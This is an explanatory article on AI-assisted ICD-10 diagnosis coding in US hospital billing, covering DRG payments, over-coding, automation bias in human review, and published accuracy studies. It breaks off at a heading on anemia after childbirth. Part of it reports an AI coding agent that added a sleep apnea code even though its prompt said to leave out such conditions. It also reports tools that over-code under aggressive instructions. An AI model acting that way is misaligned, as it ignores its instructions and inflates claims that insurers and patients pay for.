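# Automated ICD-10 code suggestion: over-coding, human review and automation bias in billing

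## How diagnosis codes set payment and where software suggests them

In automated ICD-10 code suggestion, software scans a patient's medical record and proposes diagnosis codes for the insurance claim. The codes come from the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which the World Health Organization publishes so that countries can count illness and death in the same categories. American hospitals and doctors use an expanded national version, ICD-10-CM. The edition in force since October 1, 2026 has 74,879 codes, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. For example, E87.1 is the code for low blood sodium, and D62 is for anemia after acute bleeding.

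In the United States, diagnosis codes also help set what an insurer pays. One extra diagnosis can add thousands of dollars to a hospital bill, so the insurer overpays when the record does not support a code, and the hospital loses money when it forgets one. A person usually has to approve the codes that software suggests before the claim goes out. How well this review prevents errors depends on what the coding rules require, how much each code is worth, and when in the process the software makes its suggestions.

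### From the clinician's note to the paid claim

In a hypothetical case, a hospital admits a 74-year-old woman with pneumonia. Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65, will pay for her stay.

A clinician examines the patient, orders an X-ray and blood tests, treats her, and takes notes. At discharge, the clinician writes a summary that lists her diagnoses. Everyone who handles the case afterward works from what the clinician wrote. Two federal agencies set the coding rules in the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026). One is the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, and the other is the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). Federal law makes the guidelines binding. The guidelines make the "provider", meaning the practitioner who is legally accountable for establishing the diagnosis,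 responsible for listing diagnoses in the record. As an exception, a nurse or social worker can document social information such as homelessness.

While the patient is still in the hospital, a documentation specialist, often a nurse, may check her chart for gaps. If the chart shows signs of a condition that nobody has named, the specialist sends the clinician a written question, called a query.

After discharge, the record goes to a coder, who is trained to turn it into codes. The coder picks one principal diagnosis, which CMS and NCHS define as the condition "established after study to be chiefly responsible for occasioning the admission". In this case, it is pneumonia. Every other condition on the claim is a secondary diagnosis. The coder also marks whether each condition was present when the patient arrived.

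A program called a grouper then sorts the stay into a diagnosis-related group, or DRG, the category that sets the payment. CMS says the grouper uses the diagnosis and procedure codes and the patient's age, sex and discharge status, so it does not read the chart itself. Medicare has 768 DRGs in fiscal year 2027, down from 772 the year before, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates*.

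The billing office assembles the claim, runs automated checks on it and sends it to the insurer. Those checks can catch an invalid code but not a valid code for a condition the patient never had, because the claim contains nothing to compare the code with. The insurer can't detect such a code from the claim either, so it can pay and ask for the record later, or dispute the bill. Some commercial insurers use automated rules to cut the payment without looking at the record. The American Hospital Association attacks this practice as "downcoding" in *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026).

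This division of labor varies by country. In Scandinavia, junior doctors commonly do the coding and medical secretaries check it, according to Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*. The United States and Britain treat coding as a profession with its own training, so trial results from one country may not apply to another.

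### When a secondary diagnosis may go on the claim

A hospital may not bill for everything that is wrong with a patient. Where the code book itself gives no direction, CMS and NCHS limit secondary diagnoses to clinically significant conditions that affect the patient's care by requiring at least one of the following:

- clinical evaluation
- therapeutic treatment
- diagnostic procedures
- a longer hospital stay
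- increased nursing care or monitoring

One item is enough, which makes this a fairly low bar. A condition that led to a single follow-up scan arguably clears it. The rule does exclude leftovers: diagnoses from an earlier episode that have no bearing on the current stay. Some clinicians carry such diagnoses forward into the discharge summary, and the coder is supposed to leave them out even though they appear there in the clinician's own words. (A separate set of history codes exists for past conditions that do influence current care.)

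The rule for test results is stricter. Suppose the pneumonia patient's blood sodium is 129, below the normal range, which starts at about 135. An inpatient coder may not code this as hyponatremia (low sodium) unless the provider indicates that it is clinically significant. If the clinician restricted the patient's fluids and repeated the test but did not document hyponatremia, the coder or documentation specialist may ask whether to add the diagnosis. If the clinician then documents it, E87.1 can go on the claim. If the clinician saw the result, considered it unimportant and did nothing, there is no code to report.

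A diagnosis can be medically correct and still not be reportable. Someone evaluating coding software can therefore mistake a non-reportable suggestion for a correct one if they check only whether the patient had the condition.

The correct code also depends on the setting. If an inpatient's final diagnosis reads "probable pneumonia", CMS and NCHS tell the coder to report pneumonia as if it were established. For an office visit, the same diagnosis does not support the pneumonia code, so the coder reports symptoms such as cough or fever instead. A tool built on hospital stays would need to treat the phrase differently in outpatient clinics.

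### What one added diagnosis is worth

Medicare gives each DRG a weight based on the average cost of such stays. The basic payment is the weight multiplied by a national dollar rate. Many DRGs come in families that share a principal diagnosis and differ only in the severity of the secondary diagnoses. A CC is a secondary diagnosis that CMS counts as a complication or comorbidity (a condition that exists alongside the main one). An MCC is a major complication or comorbidity.

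Simple pneumonia has three payment groups. Under CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026), a stay with at least one major complication or comorbidity (MCC) goes to DRG 193, a stay with a complication or comorbidity (CC) but no MCC goes to 194, and a stay with neither goes to 195. Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* pricing list gives the federal weights for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026. For the same year, the Illinois hospital association's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary* gives a national operating rate of $6,752.61 and a capital rate of $524.15, for a total of $7,276.76.

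| DRG | Secondary diagnoses | Weight | Average stay | Weight × $7,276.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | No CC or MCC | 0.6285 | 2.7 days | $4,573 |
| 194 | At least one CC, no MCC | 0.8059 | 3.4 days | $5,864 |
| 193 | At least one MCC | 1.3144 | 4.9 days | $9,565 |

Hyponatremia (E87.1) is a complication or comorbidity (CC). If the coder reports pneumonia with no CC or major CC (MCC), the hospital's basic payment is $4,573. Adding E87.1 raises it to $5,864, an increase of $1,291 or 28%. If the added diagnosis were an MCC, such as acute respiratory failure, the payment would more than double. In an ordinary case, the payment does not depend on how long the patient stayed or what the treatment cost.

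These are national base figures, which CMS adjusts for each hospital's local wages, readmissions and other factors. For fiscal year 2027, IHA gives rates of $6,848.98 and $540.03, about 1.5% more in total. CMS also updates the weights every year, and its *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026) has the new ones, with the complete CC and MCC lists. The three-way split for pneumonia remains in place.

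A second CC adds nothing to the DRG payment. Once the pneumonia claim has one, only an MCC can raise the payment further. The same code can therefore add $1,291 to one claim and nothing to another, depending on the other codes on the claim. The amount also depends on the DRG family. For heart failure, the first CC adds about $2,059 at the 2026 rates. For pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, CMS separates only stays with an MCC from stays without one, so a hyponatremia code would not change the payment. Anyone deciding which suggestions to check most closely can calculate a code's effect in advance by running the grouper with and without it.

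CMS decides which codes count as CCs, and the list changes. Until September 30, 2026, a documented code for homelessness counted as a CC and could move a pneumonia stay from DRG 195 to DRG 194. CMS removed that status for fiscal year 2027, along with that of the codes for inadequate and unstable housing, according to *CMS Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2026) from AHIMA, the professional association for coders and other health information staff. Hospitals may still report the homelessness code, but it no longer raises the payment.

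Diagnosis codes also affect payment through a second system, called risk adjustment. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover Medicare patients for a fixed sum per member, and the government pays more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. Here the insurer gains from an added code, which is one reason insurers search old medical records for diagnoses. The AHA cites a 2025 report from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, as finding that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. The AHA has an interest in raising this because it represents hospitals in disputes with insurers, but hospitals are not the only ones with an incentive to over-code.

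### Over-coding, upcoding and under-coding

Over-coding means reporting a diagnosis that the record does not support or that the coding rules do not allow, whatever the intent. Examples include reporting hyponatremia based only on a sodium level of 129 mmol/L, or reporting a hip fracture that healed years ago as current.

Upcoding is over-coding that raises the payment. Many writers use the word to imply intent, which can affect the legal consequences. Nobody can determine intent from a claim, or usually from a software log, so a definition that leaves out intent is more useful for measuring errors. Over-coding that leaves the payment unchanged still matters because it puts a false condition in the patient's history, where later clinicians and researchers will find it.

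Under-coding is the opposite error, leaving out a diagnosis that the record supports and the rules allow. Fixing it is a legitimate reason to buy software. If the clinician documented and treated hyponatremia but the coder overlooked it, the hospital loses $1,291 that it was due. But a tool that fixes under-coding and a tool that causes over-coding both increase revenue by raising coding intensity, the number and severity of the diagnoses reported for a given group of patients. A hospital that sees its payments rise after installing such a tool therefore learns very little about whether the added codes are correct.

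### Coding rose before generative AI

Coding intensity increased while human coders did most of the coding. *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19*, a 2021 brief from the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers fiscal years 2014 through 2019. Over that period, the number of Medicare stays billed at the highest severity level rose by almost 20%, while the number at every other level fell. In 2019, stays at the highest level accounted for nearly half of the $109.8 billion Medicare spent on inpatient hospital care.

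Two details in the brief suggest that greater sickness is not the full explanation. The average length of the highest-severity stays fell, although sicker patients ordinarily stay longer. And more than half of these stays had only one diagnosis that qualified them for that level, so removing a single code would have lowered the payment. For pneumonia, the difference in payment between severity levels was about what it is now. Healthcare Dive's report on the brief gave $4,175 for the lowest severity and $8,505 for the highest.

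The inspector general worked from claims, though, and claims alone cannot show that any given code was wrong. CMS declined to conduct the targeted reviews the brief recommended, and the American Hospital Association objected that the analysis ignored increasingly complex care, as HFMA (2021) reported. The country also switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM in October 2015, in the middle of the period, and more detailed codes can shift recorded severity by themselves.

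In *Upcoding Linked to Up to Two-Thirds of Growth in Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024) tried to separate upcoding from changes in patients, using data from five states. The two-thirds figure is an upper bound, so at least a third of the growth had other causes. Still, it seems likely that a good part of the rise came from how hospitals coded. Some hospitals already had simpler coding software in those years, but the trend began before the newer tools that might accelerate it. A rise in high-intensity coding after a hospital installs one of these tools is therefore weak evidence against the tool unless the analysis accounts for the earlier trend.

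### Four kinds of software

Vendors use the term "AI for coding" for products that do quite different jobs, and who can catch a mistake depends on which job the product does.

**Note-writing tools**, which vendors call ambient listening, record the conversation between clinician and patient and turn it into a structured note. Even a tool that suggests no codes affects coding, because it increases the volume and specificity of what the record contains (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*). The clinician is supposed to read and correct the note before signing it. If the clinician misses a wrong diagnosis, it becomes part of the official record, and a coder who later checks the record will find support for the corresponding code.

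In **computer-assisted coding**, software scans the finished record and gives the coder a list of suggestions, which are codes that no person has yet approved. Under AHIMA's definition of the term, which Chomutare and colleagues quote, the software generates codes for a person to check against the clinical documentation. In the approval step, that person accepts, changes or rejects each suggestion before the hospital bills it.

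**Prompts to the clinician** automate the documentation specialist's job. The software detects the sodium of 129 and asks the clinician whether to add hyponatremia. This moves approval earlier, to someone who knows the patient but may know little about coding rules and is probably in a hurry. Once the clinician clicks yes, the diagnosis enters the record as the provider's own statement, so a coder who later compares the claim with the record will find that they match.

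**Autonomous coding** sends codes to billing without anyone reviewing the individual claim, so the remaining protection is any sampling the hospital does afterwards. Products that vendors call autonomous may still pass uncertain cases to a coder. Chomutare and colleagues wrote in 2025 that complete automation was nearly impossible with the methods of the time, but hospitals were already testing such products, and that judgment may already be out of date.

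A hospital can run several of these tools at once. A note-writing tool produces a longer note, and a coding tool then uses that note, the laboratory results and the patient's list of past problems to suggest more diagnoses. Wennberg and colleagues describe this sequence and suspect it has contributed to a rise in coded severity, including coded anemia after childbirth. They wrote for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, who pay these bills. The AHA calls such accusations unsubstantiated and attributes rising intensity to an older, sicker population and to simpler cases moving out of hospitals. It cites a rise of about 5% in a standard index of patient severity between 2019 and 2024. But that index is calculated from the DRG weights of the stays, so either sicker patients or heavier coding could raise it.

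Data on how many hospitals use these tools are limited and two years old. Wennberg and colleagues cite a 2024 federal survey in which nearly 33% of American hospitals reported using generative AI for any purpose, and much of that use may be unrelated to billing. They also cite a fall 2024 survey, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, with responses from 43 non-profit hospital organizations. Of these, 60% (about 26) were testing or had fully deployed ambient listening, and 45% (about 19) were testing or fully deploying autonomous coding. These percentages combine pilots with routine use. Adoption is probably higher by now. The financial incentive to adopt these tools is strong, and one vendor of coding software advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent, from day one.

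### Automation bias

Hospitals' main assurance is that a person checks the codes. In its August 2026 fact sheet, the AHA maintains that "human validation remains essential" to the integrity of coding, even as AI tools make it more precise. Whether validation works depends on how people actually behave when software suggests an answer.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. A coder shows this bias by approving a suggested E87.1 code that they would have left off if working alone, when the chart contains one low sodium reading and no sign that any clinician evaluated, treated or mentioned it. A coder who approves the same code because the clinician's note is ambiguous has made a judgment call, and another careful coder might make the same one. The two approvals look identical on the claim, so telling them apart requires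 checking the record and knowing what the same coder would have done without the suggestion.

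## How the software picks codes and why it can pick too many

Precision and recall measure the accuracy of the software's suggestions. Precision is the share of suggested codes that are correct, and it falls when the software over-codes. Recall is the share of correct codes that the software suggests, and under-coding lowers it. Suppose the pneumonia patient's stay has ten correct codes and the software suggests eight codes, six of them correct. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%.

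Researchers often combine precision and recall in a single score called F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.67 in this example. A tool with 60% precision and 75% recall also scores 0.67, but it would add an average of five wrong codes to such a stay instead of two. F1 is therefore a poor guide to over-coding, although many papers report it as their main result.

### From the chart to a list of codes

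Developers train a classifier on thousands of past discharge summaries and the codes that coders billed for each stay, and it learns which words tend to go with which codes. For a new summary, it calculates a separate probability for every code in its training data, giving extra weight to the passages most relevant to that code. It then suggests each code whose probability is above a cut-off. PLM-ICD, a classifier from 2022, works this way, and researchers still use it as a standard comparison.

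For the patient with a sodium of 129, a classifier might give hyponatremia (E87.1) a probability of 0.6 because coders at that hospital usually billed it when a summary mentioned low sodium and restricted fluids. The calculation doesn't include the rule that a provider has to document the condition. A classifier also can't suggest a code that is missing from its training data. Much of the research uses MIMIC, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) points out that MIMIC contains only about a tenth of the ICD-10-CM codes.

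A large language model can write the codes itself. The user supplies a note and asks for the codes, and the model generates each one piece by piece, as it would any other text. It can produce any code in the book, and also codes that don't exist. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a test in which a model could question a simulated clinician who had the official descriptions of the correct codes. The model still had to write the codes from memory, and it reached an F1 of only 0.44 on one set of synthetic notes. One of its errors was M54.50 where the reference had M54.5. (Both mean low back pain. The United States replaced M54.5 with M54.50 and two other codes in October 2021, so the "wrong" answer is the one a biller would need today.)

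Fine-tuning, which is further training on notes with known codes, helps a great deal. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3-70B, an open model from Meta, on synthetic notes. The model's F1 score for exact diagnosis codes on other synthetic notes rose from 0.18 to 0.70.

A third approach is to look codes up. The model names the condition in words, a search program finds the entries in the code index closest in meaning, and the model chooses among them. Some systems also retrieve old charts that resemble the new one and the codes coders gave them, so they pick up past coding habits much as a classifier does. A lookup can confirm that a code exists and that its description fits, but not that the patient had the condition or that the rules allow the hospital to report it. *LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026)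 makes this point about the lookup table in its own system.

Multi-step systems imitate a trained coder. Motzfeldt and colleagues split the work into four steps, following a procedure that Britain's National Health Service teaches its coders:

1. Extract the passages that might justify a code.
2. Find matching terms in the alphabetical index. This separates, for example, sepsis from anthrax (A22.7) from sepsis after a procedure (T81.44).
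3. Check the candidates against the code hierarchy and the guidelines for the relevant chapter.
4. Resolve codes that exclude each other, and put the rest in order.

The first step produced a very large number of candidate codes, and the later steps removed most of the wrong ones. Precision rose from about 6% after the first step to about 40% after the fourth, while recall fell from 62% to 47%. More than half of the final codes were still not in the reference set, which contained the codes human coders had assigned.

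Newer systems, called agents, let the model decide the order of the steps. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave six language models tools for searching the index, opening the full entry for a code and consulting the official guidelines. The system blocked invented codes by rejecting any code that the model had not first found by searching. The models still submitted wrong codes, and they had first opened the full entry for 74% to 95% of these, depending on the model. The researchers attribute these errors to clinical judgment, which a better code book would not fix.

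### Accuracy since 2024

In 2024, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*. They gave general-purpose models the official descriptions of codes and asked for the matching codes. Every model gave the exact code less than half the time. People still quote this result, but it comes from older models that had to produce codes without looking them up, and few developers would now build a product that way.

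Yock and colleagues compared the main methods on the same 150 MIMIC discharge summaries. The table shows F1 scores by how often a code occurs in the classifier's training data.

| Method | Rare codes (up to 100 times) | Uncommon codes (101–1,000) | Common codes (over 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (PLM-ICD) | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 from memory | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent with lookup tools | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
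| Claude Opus 4.6 in a fixed four-step workflow | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Lookup tools roughly doubled the score on rare codes, mostly by removing wrong codes. Precision on rare codes rose from 13% to 32%, and recall from 32% to 40%. The classifier did best on common codes, but training on records from the same hospital gave it an advantage. The fixed workflow appears to be the best all-round method in the table, but it scored almost zero on a separate set of injury and external-cause codes because it failed to retrieve the companion codes that the guidelines require. No method was best everywhere, so a hospital choosing a product would need results for its own mix of patients.

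Scores for general-purpose models have continued to rise. The testing company Vals AI runs MedCode, a private benchmark with answers supplied by certified coders. Vals AI reported that in early 2026 most leading models scored between 49% and 53% and had more trouble with mental health diagnoses than with conditions such as diabetes. By October 29, Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026) showed Claude Opus 5 leading with 63.57%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 59.06% and Gemini 4 Argon at 58.80%. These accuracy figures don't show whether the errors are extra codes or missing ones.

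Specialized products may do better. The coding company Corti, where several of the *Code Like Humans* researchers work, says its system beat Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two public benchmarks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Corti releases agentic model for medical coding, says it outperforms OpenAI, Anthropic*. Because Corti is comparing its own product with competitors, buyers should ask for the precision and recall behind the claim.

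### Where to set the cut-off

A tool that calculates probabilities needs a rule for when to suggest a code, and the rule should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that a code is correct, *x* the harm from suggesting a wrong code and *m* the harm from missing a correct one.

If the software suggests the code, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *x*, because the suggestion is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. If the software leaves the code out, the expected cost is *p* × *m*. Suggesting is cheaper when

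(1 − *p*)*x* < *pm*

Adding *px* to both sides gives *x* < *p*(*x* + *m*), so the software should suggest the code when

***p* > *x* / (*x* + *m*)**

If a missed code and an extra code are treated as equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5, and the software suggests only codes that are more likely right than wrong. If a missed code is treated as four times as bad as an extra one, the cut-off falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the software will suggest a code with only a 25% chance of being correct. Each code added by lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2 is more likely wrong than right, though the list as a whole may still be mostly right because many codes score far above the cut-off.

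The cut-off depends heavily on whose costs count. For the pneumonia patient with no other complication or comorbidity (CC), a correct E87.1 is worth $1,291 to the hospital, and a wrong one costs Medicare the same amount. Someone who cares equally about both errors would set *x* and *m* equal and use a cut-off of 0.5. If a hospital counts only its own money and expects a wrong code to cost it $100 on average in staff time, repayments and penalties, its cut-off would be 100/1,391, or about 0.07.

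A reasonable argument for a low cut-off is that coders will reject the wrong suggestions, but its strength depends on how many they reject. Suppose rejecting a suggestion takes $1 of a coder's time, and any wrong E87.1 that gets through causes a $1,291 overpayment. If coders reject 90% of the wrong suggestions, the expected cost of a wrong suggestion, *x*, is 1 + 0.1 × 1,291, or about $130, and the cut-off is 0.09. If they reject only half, *x* is about $647 and the cut-off is 0.33. Both figures assume that the coder would have overlooked the code without a suggestion. If coders find most such codes on their own, a miss by the software costs less, and the cut-off should be higher. A hospital that has never measured how many wrong suggestions its coders reject has no basis for choosing the lower cut-off.

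The formula also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 20% of the codes with a score of 0.2 are correct. Scores that are calibrated at one hospital may not be calibrated at another. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM...* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Taiwanese study, reports that BERT, an older type of language model, had a precision of 0.875 at the hospital that supplied its training data and 0.137 at a second hospital.

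Developers often choose the cut-off that gives the best F1, as Yock and colleagues did when they set PLM-ICD's at 0.45. With calibrated probabilities, 0.45 would be the right cut-off if missing a code were about 1.2 times as bad as adding an extra one, but they did not choose it for that reason. A buyer may never learn what cut-off a product uses.

A language model that writes codes has no visible cut-off, but its instructions can have much the same effect. In one version of their agent, Yock and colleagues gave the model a list of candidates from the classifier and told it to submit each one "unless the note clearly contradicts the code". That instruction allows codes for conditions the chart never mentions, whereas coding rules require the chart to support each code. In the same prompt, they also told the model to leave out past conditions that nobody had managed during the stay, so one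 instruction favored more codes and the other favored fewer.

Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such instructions in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*. They described coding style on ten scales, such as how readily a coder infers diagnoses from laboratory results and drugs, and added the description to the prompt for Claude Opus 4.8. With the model and notes unchanged, setting every scale to its most aggressive level lowered F1 for diagnosis codes by 10 to 21 points on each of five sets of notes. Anyone who audits such a product should therefore ask to see the prompt and a record of changes to it.

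Feedback can also shift the balance between precision and recall. Ghaffari and colleagues, at the health services company Optum, had one copy of GPT-5 propose codes and another judge them. After they supplied lessons drawn from errors in 25 charts, precision rose from 36.1% to 40.3% and recall fell from 48.0% to 44.8%. F1 barely changed, and the overall effect was roughly that of a higher cut-off.

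### Where the extra codes come from

Past illnesses probably mislead the software most easily, because those diagnoses do appear in the chart. Dai and colleagues found that the medical history section improved their model more than any other addition to the discharge diagnosis. They also warned that relying on it naively may raise recall but lower precision, since a history mixes active conditions with inactive ones that a coder has to leave out. The warning is sensible, but their own results don't show a loss of precision. In the model they trained to handle every combination of sections, both precision and recall rose as they added more of the record.

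Yock and colleagues give an example of the error. A patient came in with abdominal pain and was discharged with a diagnosis of colitis versus appendicitis. The agent correctly coded both, as the inpatient rule on uncertain diagnoses requires. It also coded obstructive sleep apnea from the past history, although nobody had managed it during the stay and the prompt said to leave such conditions out. The researchers call the agent's reasoning defensible, which suggests that a reviewer could easily have agreed with it.

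Restricting the software to the discharge diagnosis would not solve the problem. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the Taiwanese model, includes a sample summary for a woman with a broken wrist. Her discharge diagnosis also lists "underlying diseases", including recurrent cervical cancer and a kidney problem treated with a stent. Someone has to use the rest of the chart to work out which of these mattered to this admission.

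Software can suggest a diagnosis code from a single laboratory value. If coders at a hospital often billed hyponatremia when the sodium was low, a classifier can learn the link between the number and the code without learning that a clinician has to connect them. A language model can make the same link from general medical knowledge. Insurers blame this practice for part of their rising costs, and Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) quotes them as saying that such diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values". But software does not always do this. In the abdominal pain case, the agent did not assign a code for a raised white cell count, because it was part of the inflammation.

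**Copied text** makes weak evidence look strong. Clinicians often copy the previous day's note into the new one, so a diagnosis that one doctor considered on the first day may appear in every later note. A person may recognize the repetition, but software that treats each mention as separate support may raise the probability of the code each time. Dai and colleagues removed near-duplicate summaries from their training data, which raised precision on live records from 0.784 to 0.794, but this would not stop the software from counting the same copied text more than once within a chart.

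**Missed negation** occurs when software treats a condition the patient denied having as a diagnosis. The woman with the broken wrist denied having diabetes and chronic kidney disease, but her history lists hypertension between the two, marked with a plus sign as present. Software that mainly matches terms can suggest codes for all three. Current language models handle plain denials much better than keyword software does, but they can still misread abbreviations and lists that have lost their formatting.

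**Symptoms coded beside their cause** are a different kind of mistake, because the patient did have them. Pneumonia usually causes a cough and a fever, and the coding rules treat these as part of the pneumonia. Dai and colleagues found that even their best model occasionally added vague symptom codes when the chart also gave the specific cause. Most of these codes don't raise the payment, so they are usually over-coding without upcoding, but they give coders more to check.

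**Training on over-coded claims** builds earlier errors into the software. A classifier learns to reproduce the codes that coders billed, including those the chart didn't support. The problem is worse when developers train on discharge summaries alone. The coders behind MIMIC worked from the whole inpatient record, and Motzfeldt and colleagues note that many of their codes never appear in the notes that researchers use. Some of those codes had support elsewhere in the record and some had none. In both cases, the training text contains no evidence for the code, so the model learns to predict it from whatever usually accompanies it. If a vendor later retrains the product on suggestions that coders approved, the model also learns from any wrong approvals.

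A vendor that sells its software by promising hospitals more revenue has a reason to choose a low cut-off, to search hardest for diagnoses that raise the payment, and to count each accepted code as a success. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that the makers of billing tools deny that AI is driving up costs and blame the billing system itself. The payment rules did create the incentive long before these products existed, but the software can suggest codes that raise the payment much faster than a coder can. A buyer can test for this bias by checking whether the software suggests removing such codes as readily as it suggests adding them.

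### Errors run in both directions

A tool adds more codes than it misses only when its precision is lower than its recall. Published scores differ on which is lower, so they don't show that these tools over-code by nature, even though extra codes can arise in many ways. The table converts the scores into errors for every 100 codes in the reference set.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Codes missed | Wrong codes added |
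|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, live hospital data | 0.807 | 0.752 | 25 | 18 |
| Dai and colleagues, second hospital | 0.685 | 0.594 | 41 | 27 |
| Yock and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 agent | 0.57 | 0.45 | 55 | 34 |
| Yock and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 agent | 0.36 | 0.43 | 57 | 76 |
| Ghaffari and colleagues, GPT-5 without feedback | 0.36 | 0.48 | 52 | 85 |
| Cook and colleagues, expert-accepted codes | 0.32 | 0.86 | 14 | 187 |

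(The last two rows are approximate because the papers average the scores over charts.)

The first row deserves the most weight because its data came from a working hospital. Dai and colleagues collected 10,688 records at a medical center in Kaohsiung in late 2024, during a trial with ten professional coders. Their best model, a fine-tuned version of BioMistral, missed more codes than it wrongly added. The same was true at the second hospital, where both kinds of error were more common. The model could not suggest the code for a personal history of COVID-19 because its training data ended in March 2021 and didn't include that code. At the second hospital, it also missed codes because clinicians scattered relevant details across the record instead of listing them under the discharge diagnosis. Some of the codes it suggested were wrong, such as a neighboring code for the wrong part of the body.

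Yock and colleagues tested six agents with the same tools and instructions. Four missed more codes than they added, while Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Large 3 added more than they missed. The tendency to over-code therefore seems to depend on the particular model and its settings, so a buyer can measure it and a vendor can change it.

The ratio Cook and colleagues report, nearly two wrong codes for every accepted one, probably overstates the problem. Experts approved or rejected labels that another automated process had proposed for 100 synthetic charts, and only approved labels counted as correct, so any valid code that process had missed counted as wrong. Even so, a gap this wide is hard to explain by labeling alone, and the researchers conclude that the model generates too many codes.

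Human coders also leave out diagnoses that software finds. *AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity*, by Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo, compares commercial coding software with the coders at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium, on 18,515 stays from 2025. The software and the coders produced the same payment group for 10,312 stays (56%). Professional coders then reviewed 2,563 stays that the software had rated as more severe than the hospital's coders had. They judged many of the added diagnoses clinically valid, which is a looser standard than reportable. The researchers still call AI alone "not reliable". Because the review covered only stays where the software had raised the severity, it could find diagnoses that people had missed but not cases where the software had rated the severity too low.

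A tool that under-codes overall can still cause overpayments. Eighteen wrong codes for every 100 correct ones is a lot, and the 25 missed codes don't cancel them out. A coder who knows the chart may add the missing codes, but the wrong ones stay on the claim unless someone rejects them. None of these tests reports precision separately for codes that raise the payment, the figure an insurer or compliance officer would most want.

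### When the reference codes are wrong too

All of these scores measure agreement with a set of reference codes, usually the ones human coders assigned. If the coders and the software make the same mistake, the scores count it as correct.

Suppose a hospital routinely bills hyponatremia for one low sodium result, and Tool A has learned to do the same. It suggests 100 codes, of which 80 match the reference, but 10 of those 80 are unsupported hyponatremia codes. Tool B makes the same suggestions without those 10, so 70 of its 90 codes match. Measured against the reference, A has a precision of 80% and B has 78%. If the other 20 suggestions from each tool are wrong, the true figures are 70% for A and 78% for B. B also loses recall, because the test counts the 10 codes it rightly left out as misses. A hospital that chose the tool with the higher scores would therefore choose the one that over-codes.

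Reference codes contain errors like these. Shing and colleagues had clinical coders audit every diagnosis code in 110 outpatient notes that two teams had coded separately. The auditors could not defend 23 of the 225 codes from one team (10%) or 31 of the 228 from the other (14%). Billing data may have a higher or lower error rate, but it seems unlikely to be free of unsupported codes when hospitals had a financial reason to add them.

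Coders also disagree without either being wrong. In that study, 73% of the codes used by at least one team were used by both, and the share rose only to 77% after the researchers removed the codes that the auditors had rejected. In one case, the teams chose entirely different codes for the same note, and the auditor accepted all of them. Disagreement can be larger for other kinds of billing codes. Nassar, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* that two expert coders chose different codes for the level of an office visit in 65 of 117 encounters (56%). Some of the suggestions marked wrong in any test are therefore codes that another competent coder would have chosen.

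In the live data from Taiwan, coders assigned many of the final codes during weeks when they saw suggestions from one of three models, including BioMistral. If they accepted some wrong suggestions, those errors entered the reference codes and made the software look more precise than it was. Dai and colleagues don't report precision separately for charts coded without AI, so the size of this effect is unknown.

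To detect errors that coders and software share, someone has to check each code against the chart and the coding rules, preferably without knowing whether a person or the software proposed it. This takes far longer than comparing two lists of codes, which may be why so few studies do it. A hospital could start with a small random sample of the codes on which its coders and software agree, since an ordinary accuracy test counts those as correct.

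## Checking claims data for over-coded conditions

Auditors don't have time to check every code against the chart, so they need a way to choose which charts to read. Insurance claims can help because they list the diagnoses alongside some of the treatment the hospital gave. If a diagnosis becomes much more common while its usual treatment doesn't, the hospital may be recording milder cases than before, or cases that don't meet the definition at all. An insurer can run this check on many hospitals without requesting any charts.

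The most detailed public example is the March 2026 brief by Wennberg and colleagues for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. They tracked D62, the code for anemia after acute bleeding, in women who had just given birth. Adding the code can move a delivery into a higher-paying DRG.

### Anemia after childbirth

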